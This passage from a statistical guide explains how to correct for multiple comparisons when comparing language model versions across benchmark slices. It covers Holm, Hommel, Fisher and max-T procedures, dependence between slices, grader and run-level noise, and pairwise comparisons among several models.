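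Conversely, every slice whose hypothesis closed testing rejects has a p-value at or below α/h. If that p-value replaces the smallest one in the unrejected group of the h largest p-values, Simes' test must reject the new group. The other p-values in the group are still above their thresholds, so the new one must be at or below its threshold, α/h.

Hommel's example has ten p-values: 0.0021, 0.0074, 0.0093, 0.0106, 0.0121, 0.0218, 0.0238, 0.0352, 0.0466 and 0.0605. Holm's procedure rejects only the first hypothesis, since 0.0074 exceeds 0.05/9. Hochberg's also rejects only the first. In Hommel's procedure, h is 5, because the five largest p-values all exceed their Simes thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The threshold for a single hypothesis is then 0.05/5, or 0.01, so Hommel's procedure rejects the first three hypotheses.

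Hommel's procedure is more powerful than Hochberg's, and simplicity is no longer a reason to prefer Hochberg's. In *A shortcut for Hommel's procedure in linearithmic time*, Meijer, Krebs and colleagues (2017) give an exact algorithm for Hommel's procedure that takes little longer than sorting the p-values, and they find no apparent speed advantage for Hochberg's. Even Hommel's original algorithm is practically instant for a few dozen slices.

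When a benchmark has many unchanged slices, Hommel's procedure improves on Holm's only for a narrow range of p-values. Suppose that 20 of 57 independent slices each have 18 discordant items that split 16 to 2, which gives p = 0.00131, and that the other 37 slices have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Holm's procedure first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/57 = 0.00088, so it rejects nothing. Hommel's procedure rejects all 20, because h is 37 and the threshold is 0.05/37 = 0.00135. But if the 20 slices had split 15 to 3, with p = 0.0075, Hommel's procedure would also reject nothing. The 37 unchanged slices keep the threshold from rising much further, however many changed slices have small p-values.

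Hommel's procedure also makes a claim depend on slices that do not pass. *A Framework for Monte Carlo based Multiple Testing* (2014) gives an example with p-values of 0.0200, 0.0283 and 1. At α = 0.05, Hommel's procedure rejects only the first hypothesis. If the second p-value rises to 0.0367, the procedure rejects none. Under Holm's procedure, a higher p-value on a slice that has failed cannot affect the result for any other slice. A developer who uses Hommel's procedure should therefore report all the p-values, including those for slices about which the developer makes no claim.

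With three or more slices, closed testing with Simes tests can also reject a group without rejecting any individual slice in it. P-values of 0.033, 0.033 and 0.90 for three slices fit a counterexample to consonance that Hemerik suggests. Simes' test rejects the group of all three slices and the pair of slices 1 and 2. It does not reject either pair that includes slice 3, so closed testing rejects neither slice 1 nor slice 2 individually. *FACT* (Dobriban, 2020) describes Hommel's procedure as consonant, which this example contradicts.

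An analyst can also choose the test of a pair to suit the expected result. Rom, Chen and McTague (2015), in *Power and Type-1 Error of Global versus Local Tests*, modify Hochberg's procedure for two one-sided hypotheses whose effects probably point the same way. At a level of 2.5%, Hochberg's procedure rejects both hypotheses if both p-values are at most 0.025, or one if its p-value is at most 0.0125. One version of their procedure rejects the hypothesis with the smaller p-value if both p-values are at most 0.05, or if the smaller is at most 0.0118. When both true effects are two standard errors, the chance of at least one rejection rises from 65.8% to 69.4%. When only one effect is real, that chance barely changes, from 41.4% to 41.3%.

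This version can never reject both hypotheses, a large drawback that the table of results doesn't show because it reports only the chance of at least one rejection. A milder version can reject both if the larger p-value is at most 0.0217, and it raises the chance of at least one rejection to 67.6%. For a developer who wants a list of changed slices, a slightly better chance of finding the first one doesn't make up for being unable to find the second.

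### Why Fisher's test rarely identifies single slices

Fisher's test is good at detecting small, widespread differences, which could make it a good local test for a model that has improved a little everywhere. In *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2011), Goeman and Solari recommended it, among other tests, for estimating how many real effects a set of hypotheses contains. In response, Westfall warned in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2011) that it can be very poor at showing which hypotheses are false.

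Westfall's example used a well-known dataset on two types of leukaemia, with one test for each of 7,129 genes. Holm's procedure found 37 genes at the 0.05 level, the strongest with an adjusted p-value of 0.0000017. Closed testing with Fisher tests found none, even though correlation between the genes makes Fisher's test reject too often. Its smallest adjusted p-value rounded to 1.000. Westfall calls it a paradox that more powerful tests of groups do not lead to more powerful tests of their members.

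In the first set of ten slices above, closed testing can make a claim about the slice at 0.001 only if it rejects every group that includes it. Each slice at 0.80 adds 0.4 to Fisher's sum but raises the critical value by about 3. Adding three of them brings the sum to 15.2 and the critical value to 15.5, which is enough to block the claim. Bonferroni and Simes tests would still reject the group with all nine slices at 0.80 included.

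The problem gets much worse with more slices. Suppose that one of 57 slices has changed and the other 56 have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. To detect the change, closed testing with Fisher tests must reject the joint hypothesis that neither the changed slice nor any of the 38 or so least significant others has changed. This requires the changed slice to have a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, whereas Bonferroni requires 0.00088. If every discordant item in the changed slice favoured the same version, McNemar's exact test would need 12 discordant items to meet Bonferroni's threshold and 48 to meet Fisher's.

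Fisher tests can do as well as Hommel's procedure for single slices. In the five-slice example, they reject the same four hypotheses if the slices are independent. Among the groups that contain slice 4, the hardest to reject is its pair with slice 5, which has a Fisher p-value of 0.038. It helps that only one slice looks unchanged.

In *Rejoinder to "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"* (2011), Goeman and Solari replied that the right local test depends on the claim. On the same leukaemia data, their method with Fisher tests gives a lower bound of 1,828 genes associated with the type of leukaemia among the 4,082 with the smallest p-values, but it can't be used to name any of them. The bound is doubtful, since they agree that correlation makes Fisher's test unreliable on these data. With Simes tests, they found the same 37 genes as Holm and evidence of 111 more that they could not name.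 Their reply is consistent with Westfall's warning, which is about naming single hypotheses. A release note usually names the subjects or languages that changed, so Simes is the safer of the two tests for that purpose.

One remedy is to make Fisher's test consonant. *A general consonance principle for closure tests based on p-values* does this for the Fisher and Stouffer tests. It applies the method to clinical trials that test a treatment in separate subgroups, which is much like comparing separate slices. The accompanying programs handle at most ten hypotheses, enough for a safety evaluation with eight categories but not for the 57 subjects of MMLU.

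### Fast methods for other tests

*Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) points out that no shortcut works for every possible local test. Dobriban's FACT (Fast Closed Testing) is an exact shortcut for a large class of them. The local test must be monotone, so that lowering a p-value never turns a rejection into a non-rejection, and symmetric, so that the result depends on the p-values but not on which slices they belong to. Groups of the same size must also use the same test. Bonferroni, Simes, Fisher and the sum of squares all qualify, as does Stouffer's test on one-sided p-values.

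These properties make it easy to find the group that is hardest to reject. To decide on a slice, FACT tests one group of each size, made up of that slice and the other slices with the largest p-values. If the test rejects this group, it also rejects every other group of the same size that includes the slice. FACT starts with the slice that has the smallest p-value and moves up until a test does not reject, then rejects the hypotheses for all the earlier slices. As in Holm's procedure, groups that include an earlier slice need no further test. For 57 slices, FACT needs at most 1,653 local tests.

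*Too Many, Too Improbable* (Mogensen and Markussen, 2021) proves a similar result for a large family of tests and adds a new one. For each j, the new test calculates the chance that at least j of k independent, uniform p-values would be as small as the j-th smallest one observed. In its simplest form, it takes the lowest of these chances and corrects for having looked at k of them. For slices 2 to 5 in the five-slice example, the lowest is the chance that at least three of four p-values would be 0.021 or less, about 0.00004. Even multiplied by four, this is far below Simes' p-value of 0.028. The new test has more power here, but Mogensen and Markussen find that it controls its error rate only when dependence between the p-values is weak.

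FACT also allows different tests for groups of different sizes. Suppose that s of m slices have really changed. Then every group of more than m − s + 1 slices includes at least two changed slices, but a smaller group may include only one. Dobriban therefore uses Simes' test for groups of up to m − s + 1 slices and higher criticism for larger groups. Higher criticism checks, over a range of cutoffs, whether more p-values fall below the cutoff than chance would explain. The analyst has to guess s in advance.

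Dobriban simulated 100 independent hypotheses and varied how many had real effects, while keeping the total strength of the effects constant. Closed testing with Fisher tests had power only when all or nearly all the hypotheses had real effects and the total was large. Simes tests lost power as the same total was spread over more hypotheses. The combined rule did about as well as Simes when there were few real effects and about as well as Fisher when there were many. Guessing too low a value for s led to fewer rejections, so Dobriban suggests erring on the high side.

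The gain was much smaller on real data. Among 452 genetic variants near a gene linked to coronary artery disease, Hommel's procedure made 24 discoveries and the combined rule made 25. Dobriban had only the variants' p-values to work with. These are probably correlated, and Dobriban considers Simes' test likely to be valid for them but is less sure about higher criticism. One extra discovery is little reason to replace Hommel's procedure with a rule that requires guessing how many slices changed.

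## How do slices depend on one another, and what does that do to the tests?

Two slices can be related through their true differences or through their sampling errors, and only the second relation affects the tests. A version that has become better at algebra has probably become better at geometry too, because the same training improved both, so the true differences on the two slices are similar. The sampling error on a slice is the gap between the paired difference on its items and the true difference on the population they were drawn from. If the two slices use separate items, drawn independently, and the two versions stay fixed, these errors are independent even when the abilities are similar. An algebra sample that happens to overstate the new version's ability does not make the geometry sample more or less likely to do so.

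This holds only if the versions stay fixed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. If a model samples a fresh answer to each question, its prediction noise is independent across questions, but the random seed of a training run affects all of the model's answers at once. That doesn't matter for a claim that one released version beats another, but it does for a claim that a new training recipe is better, because the same recipe with another seed would have produced a different model. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would explain, and on another, fewer did. A claim about a recipe therefore needs several training runs.

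### Items that belong to several slices

Correlated errors arise most simply when slices share items. Suppose that slice 1 has n₁ items, slice 2 has n₂, and n₁₂ items belong to both. If the differences on single items all have variance σ², the two averages have variances σ²/n₁ and σ²/n₂. Their covariance comes only from the shared items and equals n₁₂σ²/(n₁n₂). Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

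correlation = n₁₂ / √(n₁ × n₂).

For example, an algebra slice of 200 items and a word-problem slice of 50 might share 40 items. The correlation is then 40/√(200 × 50), or 0.4. If a slice of 100 items lies entirely inside one of 400, their correlation is 0.5.

The formula assumes that the shared items keep the same answers in both slices. If the evaluator reruns the models on those 40 questions for the second slice, the slices share only the data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the data standard error for a pair of models is typically less than half the prediction standard error, so data noise makes up less than a fifth of the variance. In that case, the correlation of 0.4 would fall below 0.08.

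### Shared passages and translations

Slices can also depend on each other without sharing any items. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests translate the same question into many languages. A group of related items like this is called a cluster.

A cluster that lies within one slice distorts that slice's own p-value, because the slice holds less independent information than its number of items suggests. Miller calculated standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 clusters, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times the unadjusted one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios are for single scores. If a paired difference on DROP had the same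 ratio, an unadjusted test at the 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis about 52% of the time.

To apply Miller's adjustment to a paired difference, the analyst adds up the deviations dᵢ − d̄ within each cluster. The analyst then squares these totals, sums them, takes the square root, and divides by the number of items to get the standard error. When every cluster has one item, this is almost exactly the usual formula.

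When a cluster spans several slices, each slice's p-value can be valid even though the slices depend on one another. MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Each language slice contains every problem once, so it needs no adjustment for clustering, but all ten slices contain the same problems. The ratio of 1.88 implies an average correlation of about 0.28 between a model's scores on two translations of the same problem, and therefore between its average scores on two language slices. The correlation between paired differences may well be lower, because subtracting one version's score from the other's removes the difficulty that both versions face.

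### Shared graders and prompts

A model often grades free-form answers, and the same grader usually scores every slice. Grading errors that are independent from one answer to the next add noise to each slice, but the paired standard error already includes this noise. Such errors create no correlation between slices with separate items.

Differences between repeated gradings of the same answers seem to be fairly small. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a classifier model scored 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which uses a panel of three grading models, found that sampling new answers added 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as grading the same answers again.

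Scores vary more between graders than between repeated gradings by the same grader. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the spread between three grading models was two to four times the spread between repeated gradings by one model. On faithfulness, one grader gave an average score of 0.898 and another 0.823. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance of the benchmark score in the default set-up to constant offsets between graders. For single scores, however, differences between the questions are the largest source of variance.

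A constant offset in a grader's scores cancels in slice comparisons, because a grader that scores both versions 0.075 too high leaves the difference between them unchanged. A grader that favours one version's style does distort the comparison, and tends to shift the results on every slice in the same direction. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gives evidence that graders disagree about which model is better. Of 15 expected orderings between pairs of models, 12 held in every repeated run of the main grader but only eight held under every grader, a disagreement that repeated runs of one grader would not have revealed.

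*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much items, prompts, graders and repeated calls each contribute to the error in a score. On 141 answers from a safety benchmark, differences between three graders made up 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular items made up another 16.7%. In this application and one on political annotation, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The correction doesn't apply directly to a difference between versions, because much of the graders' contribution cancels. Messing's statistical model also leaves out the interaction between grader and tested model, which is the part that doesn't cancel.

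The shared prompt raises the same issue. On MMLU, which needs no grader, Messing found that the wording of the prompt explained only 2.7% of the variance, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% for four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran past the length limit. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. If one model version writes longer answers than the other, a prompt like that will make it look worse on all 57 subjects.

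### Faults that affect a whole run

A run is one execution of the evaluation with a particular set of machines, limits and software. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, one model attempted the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a command-line benchmark, under six different resource limits. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than with strict limits (p < 0.01). Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks, and the extra memory also let the model use methods it could not otherwise have used. On SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

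Suppose a developer tested the old version under strict limits in spring and the new one under generous limits in autumn. The new version would look better on many slices, even if the model itself hadn't changed. Each slice's test would count the shift as a real difference, because the item-level data don't show where the shift came from. The p-values would all be invalid, and closed testing can't make them valid.

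Larger slices make this worse. Suppose the versions do not differ, but differences between the two runs shift every slice by a common amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. For the 100-item example with a standard error of 4.1 points, the false positive rate at the 5% level rises to 7.8%. For a slice with 2,000 items and the same proportion of discordant items, the standard error is 0.9 points and the false positive rate is 41%. Messing found a similar pattern in a simulation in which model graders judged matches from Chatbot Arena, a site that compares answers from two models. Confidence intervals based on one grader and one prompt were reasonable for a sample of 100 matches, but for a sample of 2,000 they contained the average over all graders and prompts only 78% of the time.

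Repeated runs solve the problem. With n items, K answers to each item in each of R independent runs, and a separate component for the run, the variance of a slice's difference is roughly

data variance / n + prediction variance / (n × K × R) + run variance / R.

More items reduce the first two terms, more answers per run reduce only the second, and only more runs reduce the last. Anthropic advises running coding evaluations at several times and on several days, partly because pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, although it did not measure this variation. Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to choose the limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

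To test for a difference without assuming anything about the size of the run effects, an analyst can pair each run of the old version with one of the new and compare the signs of the differences. The test needs at least six pairs to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05 (2/2⁶ = 0.031), or twelve with a Bonferroni correction for 57 slices. It treats the items as fixed, so its result doesn't extend to other items of the same kind. Running both versions side by side under identical conditions takes far fewer resources and removes any shift that affects them equally. Kaplan did this by serving each base model and its fine-tuned versions on the same server.

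Variation between runs does not by itself show a fault in the run. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove the randomness in a model's answers. But independent noise on the benchmark's 500 tasks could easily produce a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Kaplan saw an unmodified model's readings vary by up to about 3 points between servers, but two samples from the same model also typically differed by about 3 points.

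More persuasive evidence comes from harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its attempts. Messing estimated from 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses that the interaction between model and harness has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the harness and the choice of tasks, the intervals separated none of the pairs.

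A simple check is to compare a version with itself. Kaplan took two samples from each of 40 model configurations. The 95% confidence intervals for the differences excluded zero for two of the 40 configurations on one set of questions, one on another and none on a third, roughly as expected. A developer could do the same with every slice, using two runs from different days, because two samples from the same run would not reveal a fault that affects the whole run.

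### Which tests stay valid

If every slice has a valid p-value, dependence between slices leaves the average number of false positives unchanged but makes them occur together. For 57 unchanged slices tested at 0.05 without correction, the chance of at least one false positive is 94.6% if the errors are independent, but 65% if the z-scores are normal and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. When there are any false positives, this correlation raises their average number from 3.0 to 4.4. Most of them will point in the same direction and may look like a consistent pattern.

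Bonferroni and Holm stay valid under any dependence. *The Sequential Rejection Principle of Familywise Error Control* (Goeman and Solari, 2010) explains why they can be stricter than necessary. Both methods allow for the worst case, in which two false positives never occur together and their probabilities add up. When errors are positively correlated, false positives tend to occur together, so the actual familywise error rate is lower than α.

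Simes' test requires independence or a suitable form of positive dependence, and so do the Hommel and Hochberg procedures, which are based on it. One-sided tests based on normal z-scores qualify if no two scores are negatively correlated. The condition for two-sided tests is narrower, although z-scores with equal positive correlations meet it. Slices that share items, passages or translations usually have positively correlated errors, so Simes' test is a reasonable choice for them, though its validity isn't guaranteed. Negative correlation can arise when a grader assigns each response to exactly one category, because putting more responses in one category leaves fewer for the others.

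If the p-values for m slices can depend on one another in any way, the error rate of Simes' test can reach α multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, as Hommel showed in 1983. For 57 slices the factor is 4.6, so a test at 5% could have an error rate of 23%, although only a contrived arrangement of p-values would produce this. An analyst could remove the risk by dividing every Simes threshold by 4.6, but the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.00019 rather than 0.00088, and Bonferroni would usually be the better choice.

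Fisher's test assumes that the slices are independent. When they are positively correlated, it counts the same chance variation many times as if it were independent evidence, so it rejects too often. In the extreme case of 57 slices with identical p-values, it rejects whenever the common p-value is below 0.29, so its error rate is 29%. The sum-of-squares test has the same problem, with an error rate of about 20% when every pair of 57 slices has a correlation of 0.5.

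### Using the dependence: the max-T procedure

An analyst can also measure the dependence and use it. The max-T procedure compares each slice's statistic with the distribution of the largest statistic that chance would produce over all the slices together. Westfall and Young developed this approach in 1993, and Romano and Wolf extended it in 2005. For two model versions, it works as follows:

1. For each slice, compute T = |Σdᵢ| / √(Σdᵢ²), where dᵢ is the difference between the versions' scores on item i. For a slice with 14 discordant items favouring one version and four favouring the other, T = 10/√18 = 2.36.
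2. Toss a coin for each item. If it lands tails, reverse the sign of that item's difference in every slice that contains the item. Recompute T for every slice and record the largest value.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and add the largest T from the real data to the list. Let c be the smallest value on the list that no more than 5% of the list exceeds.
4. Reject every slice hypothesis whose T is above c. Remove those slices, find c again from the remaining ones with the same coin tosses, and continue until no slice passes.

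Reversing an item's sign swaps the two versions' scores on it, which should make no systematic difference if the versions are equally good. The analyst has to use the same coin toss for an item in every slice, as Hemerik stresses in defining the method, because this preserves the real dependence between slices in the resampled statistics. If items come in clusters, one toss decides the sign for the whole cluster, and T uses the cluster totals in place of the dᵢ. The procedure uses only the stored scores, so neither model has to be run again.

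Max-T is a shortcut for a closed test. The local test for a group of slices rejects if the largest T in the group exceeds the group's critical value. Removing slices from a group can't raise its largest resampled T, so it can't raise the critical value either. If a slice's T exceeds the critical value for the group of all remaining slices, it therefore also exceeds the critical value for any smaller group of them, and the local tests reject every such group that includes the slice. As in Holm's procedure, they have already rejected every group that includes a slice from an earlier step.

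Goeman and Solari prove control for a much wider class of stepwise procedures, which includes Holm's. Their proof requires two conditions. First, the critical values must never rise as the set of rejected hypotheses grows, even between sets that could never occur in the same analysis. They give a counterexample in which a procedure lowers its critical values from step to step but fails this condition and loses control. Second, when the procedure has rejected exactly the false null hypotheses, the chance of rejecting a true one at the next step must be at most α.

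Sign flips give exact control when, on the unchanged slices, every pattern of differences for an item or cluster is as likely as the same pattern with all its signs reversed. For right-or-wrong scores on a single slice with independent items, this symmetry follows from the null hypothesis, but it may not when several overlapping or translated slices are considered together. For example, the new version might be better on the items that two slices share and worse on the others, so that it performs the same as the old version on each slice overall. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025), in *Randomization Inference*, show that the sign-flip test for a single average remains valid in large samples without symmetry, as long as the differences have a finite variance. The same reasoning applies to several slices if each has a reasonable number of discordant items.

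Another approach replaces the coin tosses with random draws from a normal distribution. *Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012) proves that the step-down procedure then controls the familywise error rate in large samples, even when the number of hypotheses far exceeds the number of observations. This result easily covers a few dozen slices, but many slices have few discordant items, which is a reason to prefer sign flips.

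Neither approach handles a fault that affects a whole run. Such a fault shifts all the items together, and reversing signs item by item cancels that shift in the resampled statistics, while the real ones still contain it.

### Subset pivotality

The procedure generates its resampled statistics as if the versions did not differ on any slice, although the analyst expects some real differences. Westfall and Young justified this with a condition called subset pivotality, which requires that the largest statistic among any set of true null hypotheses have the same distribution whether the other null hypotheses are true or false. The procedure can then use one set of resamples for every group.

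For two model versions, the condition is usually reasonable. The statistic for biology uses only the differences on biology items, so a large improvement on law leaves its distribution unchanged. If the slices share items, a real difference on one slice can change the correlation between two statistics, but not the distribution for groups of only unchanged slices.

Ritzwoller and colleagues note that Romano and Wolf showed the condition to be unnecessary. The argument instead requires a valid test for each group and critical values that never rise as the group shrinks. For exact control with sign flips, Goeman and Solari require that the same set of flips preserve the joint distribution of all the true slices' statistics, whichever slices those are.

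Resampling can also make other local tests valid for correlated slices. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe closed testing with a resampled joint statistic for each group, and an analyst could use Fisher's sum in the same way, taking the critical value from the sign flips instead of the chi-squared table. But two groups of the same size may then have different critical values, which rules out the fast methods that treat all such groups alike. Ten slices would need up to 1,023 local tests, which is manageable, but 57 would need far too many. Max-T avoids this problem because it uses only the largest statistic, but unlike Hommel's procedure, it gains nothing from several moderately small p-values.

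### How much the correlation helps

Suppose that 57 slices have normal z-scores, and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. Each z-score can then be written as √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ, where U is a standard normal variable common to all the slices and Eᵢ is an independent one for slice i. Once U has a known value u, the slices are independent, and the chance that all 57 stay between −c and c is a simple 57th power. Averaging over the possible values of u gives

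P(no z-score beyond ±c) = ∫ φ(u) × [Φ((c − √ρ u)/√(1 − ρ)) − Φ((−c − √ρ u)/√(1 − ρ))]⁵⁷ du,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The critical value for max-T's first step is the c that makes this probability 0.95:

| Method | Critical z-score | Equivalent p-value for one slice |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 3.33 | 0.00088 |
| Max-T, correlation 0 | 3.32 | 0.00090 |
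| Max-T, correlation 0.5 | 3.17 | 0.0015 |
| Max-T, correlation 0.9 | 2.61 | 0.0091 |

Max-T gains almost nothing when the slices are independent, as the subjects of MMLU nearly are. Even a correlation of 0.5 lowers the critical value by only 5%, so an analyst would need about 9% fewer items to detect the same difference with 50% probability. At a correlation of 0.9, the analyst would need 38% fewer. There is therefore little reason to replace Holm's procedure when slices share a fifth of their items, but a strong reason when they are nearly the same items under different labels.

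Reducing the noise often helps more. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise when two similar models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models with one answer per question needs a gap of about 11 points to reach p = 0.05. Pairing the results by question lowers this to about 8 points, and averaging many answers per question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

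### The gain from small slices

Max-T also gains from the limited number of p-values that right-or-wrong scores can produce, even without any correlation. The earlier example of law, biology and history had no shared items, so its max-T p-values can be calculated exactly:

| Slice | Split | T | Holm, adjusted p-value | Max-T, adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 13 to 2 | 2.84 | 0.0222 | 0.0131 |
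| Biology | 15 to 4 | 2.52 | 0.0384 | 0.0266 |
| History | 14 to 4 | 2.36 | 0.0384 | 0.0309 |

Holm multiplies law's p-value of 0.0074 by three, as if biology and history each also had a 0.0074 probability of a result at least as extreme. But biology has 19 discordant items, so it can reach law's T only with a split at least as uneven as 16 to 3, which has a probability of 0.0044. History needs a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2, which has a probability of 0.0013. Adding the three probabilities gives 0.0131.

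The gain can be much larger when many slices are very small. A slice with eight discordant items cannot have a p-value below 2/2⁸, or 0.0078, even if all eight favour the same version. If 40 of 57 slices have eight or fewer discordant items, those 40 cannot produce a false positive at any threshold below 0.0078, so the correction needs to cover only the other 17. Their threshold rises from 0.00088 to 0.05/17, or 0.0029, and a slice with 18 discordant items can pass with a split of 16 to 2 instead of needing 17 to 1.

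Tarone published this refinement of Bonferroni in 1990, and it is valid under any dependence between the slices. An analyst may set slices aside in this way because McNemar's test conditions on the number of discordant items and uses only how they split. Choosing slices by how lopsided their splits are would invalidate the test. Max-T makes the adjustment automatically, because T for a slice with eight discordant items cannot exceed √8, or about 2.83, however the coin tosses fall.

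### How many resamples are enough?

A resampled p-value is the share of resamples with a statistic at least as large as the one from the real data. Ritzwoller and colleagues count the real data as one of the resamples, which keeps the p-value valid for any number of random flips. With 1,000 random flips, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/1,001. Leaving out the real data could give a p-value of zero, which is never valid.

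This limit can prevent Holm's procedure from rejecting any hypothesis. With 57 slices, its first step multiplies the smallest p-value by 57. After 1,000 random flips, the result is at least 57/1,001, or 0.057, which exceeds 0.05 even if one version wins on every discordant item of every slice. A rejection is possible only with at least 1,139 flips, and reliable only with many more. With 10,000 flips, a p-value near Bonferroni's threshold is based on only about nine flips that give a difference at least as extreme as the observed one, so it would typically vary by a third from one set of flips to the next. With 100,000 flips, the variation is about a tenth. McNemar's exact test avoids the problem for right-or-wrong scores on unclustered items, because it requires no resampling.

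Max-T needs fewer flips because its critical value only has to mark off the top 5% of the largest statistics, and with 1,000 flips about 50 values lie above it. The tail probability at the estimated critical value typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points. With 10,000 flips the typical error is 0.2 points, and a computer can run them in seconds on stored scores for 57 slices.

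## What changes when three or more models are compared?

Developers often compare more than two models, for example a new release, its predecessor and a smaller model from the same family. On each slice, three models A, B and C form three pairs. The null hypothesis for each pair is that the two models have the same average score on the population the items come from. If A and B have the same average, and B and C do too, then so do A and C, so exactly two of the three hypotheses can never be true. Closed testing only has to account for combinations that can occur, which makes the correction less strict.

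### Three models

Three unrelated slices form seven groups, and each needs its own local test. With three pairs of models, every group of two or more pairs amounts to the same hypothesis, that all three models are equal. That leaves four hypotheses to test: this overall one and the three pairs. As Goeman and Solari (2021) explain in *Comparing Three Groups*, a closed test for three groups always has two steps:

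1. Test the overall null hypothesis at level α.
2. If the test rejects, test each pair at level α, with no further correction.

This is the two-stage scheme that failed for 57 subjects. It works for three models because, if they are not all equal, at most one pair can be equal, so only that pair's comparison can produce a false claim of a difference.

Suppose the p-values are 0.012 for A and B, 0.035 for A and C, and 0.40 for B and C. Holm's procedure rejects the hypothesis for A and B but stops there, because 0.035 is greater than 0.05/2. The closed test also rejects the hypothesis for A and C. Using Bonferroni, its p-value for the overall null hypothesis is 3 × 0.012 = 0.036, so it rejects that hypothesis and can then compare each pair's p-value with the full 0.05. A pair's adjusted p-value is the larger of its own p-value and the overall one, which is 0.036 for both rejected pairs.

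The analyst can choose any valid overall test, as long as they choose it before seeing the results. Tukey's test, for example, uses the largest of the three differences. The closed test requires Tukey's threshold only for the first rejection, while many textbooks apply it to all three pairs. The closed version therefore never rejects fewer hypotheses than Tukey's standard method. Goeman and Solari simulated three groups of six observations with true means of 2, 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the closed version rejected at least one more hypothesis in 25% of cases.

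If one pair matters most, such as the new release and its predecessor, the test of that pair can also serve as the overall test. This is valid because the pair must be equal if all three models are. The main comparison needs no correction, but if it fails, the analyst can't claim anything about the other two pairs. Goeman and Solari illustrate this drawback with the weights of 30 plants grown under standard conditions or one of two treatments. The p-values are 0.194 for the control and treatment I, 0.088 for the control and treatment II, and 0.004 for the two treatments. An ordinary F-test of all three groups gives 0.016, so the analyst can claim that the treatments differ. If the analyst had instead chosen the control and treatment I as the main pair, that test would have failed and no differences could be claimed.

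If the two treatments differ, as their result indicates, the control must differ from at least one of them. No single test supports this conclusion, and the data do not show which one differs.

The two-step procedure fails with four models. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and D is much worse. The overall test nearly always rejects because of D, and the analyst then tests the three true hypotheses (A = B, A = C and B = C) at 0.05 each. With normal z-scores, the chance of at least one false claim is about 12%.

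### Sets of pairs that can be equal together

For four or more models, the analyst has to work out which combinations of true hypotheses are possible. An exhaustive set is a set of hypotheses that could all be true while all the others are false. Each one corresponds to a way of sorting the models into groups of equal models. If A, B and C are equal, and D and E are equal but different from them, the exhaustive set contains the hypotheses for the pairs AB, AC, BC and DE.

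Five models can be sorted in 52 ways. In one of them no two models are equal, which leaves 51 exhaustive sets with at least one pair. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, give the counts for four to nine models:

| Models | Pairs | Sets of pairs | Exhaustive sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 51 |
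| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 202 |
| 7 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 876 |
| 8 | 28 | about 270 million | 4,139 |
| 9 | 36 | about 69 billion | 21,146 |

Closed testing needs a local test only for the exhaustive sets, because the proof of familywise control depends on the test of the set of all true hypotheses, which is always exhaustive.

### Shaffer's procedure and Bergmann and Hommel's

Shaffer published a simple way to use these constraints in 1986. It works like Holm's procedure, but at each step it divides α by the largest number of hypotheses that could still be true. With five models, the number of equal pairs can only be 10, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0. If even one pair differs, the most equal pairs possible is six, when four models are equal and the fifth is different. After the first rejection, Shaffer's divisor therefore drops from 10 to 6, and Holm's drops to 9. The full sequences are:

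| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holm | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
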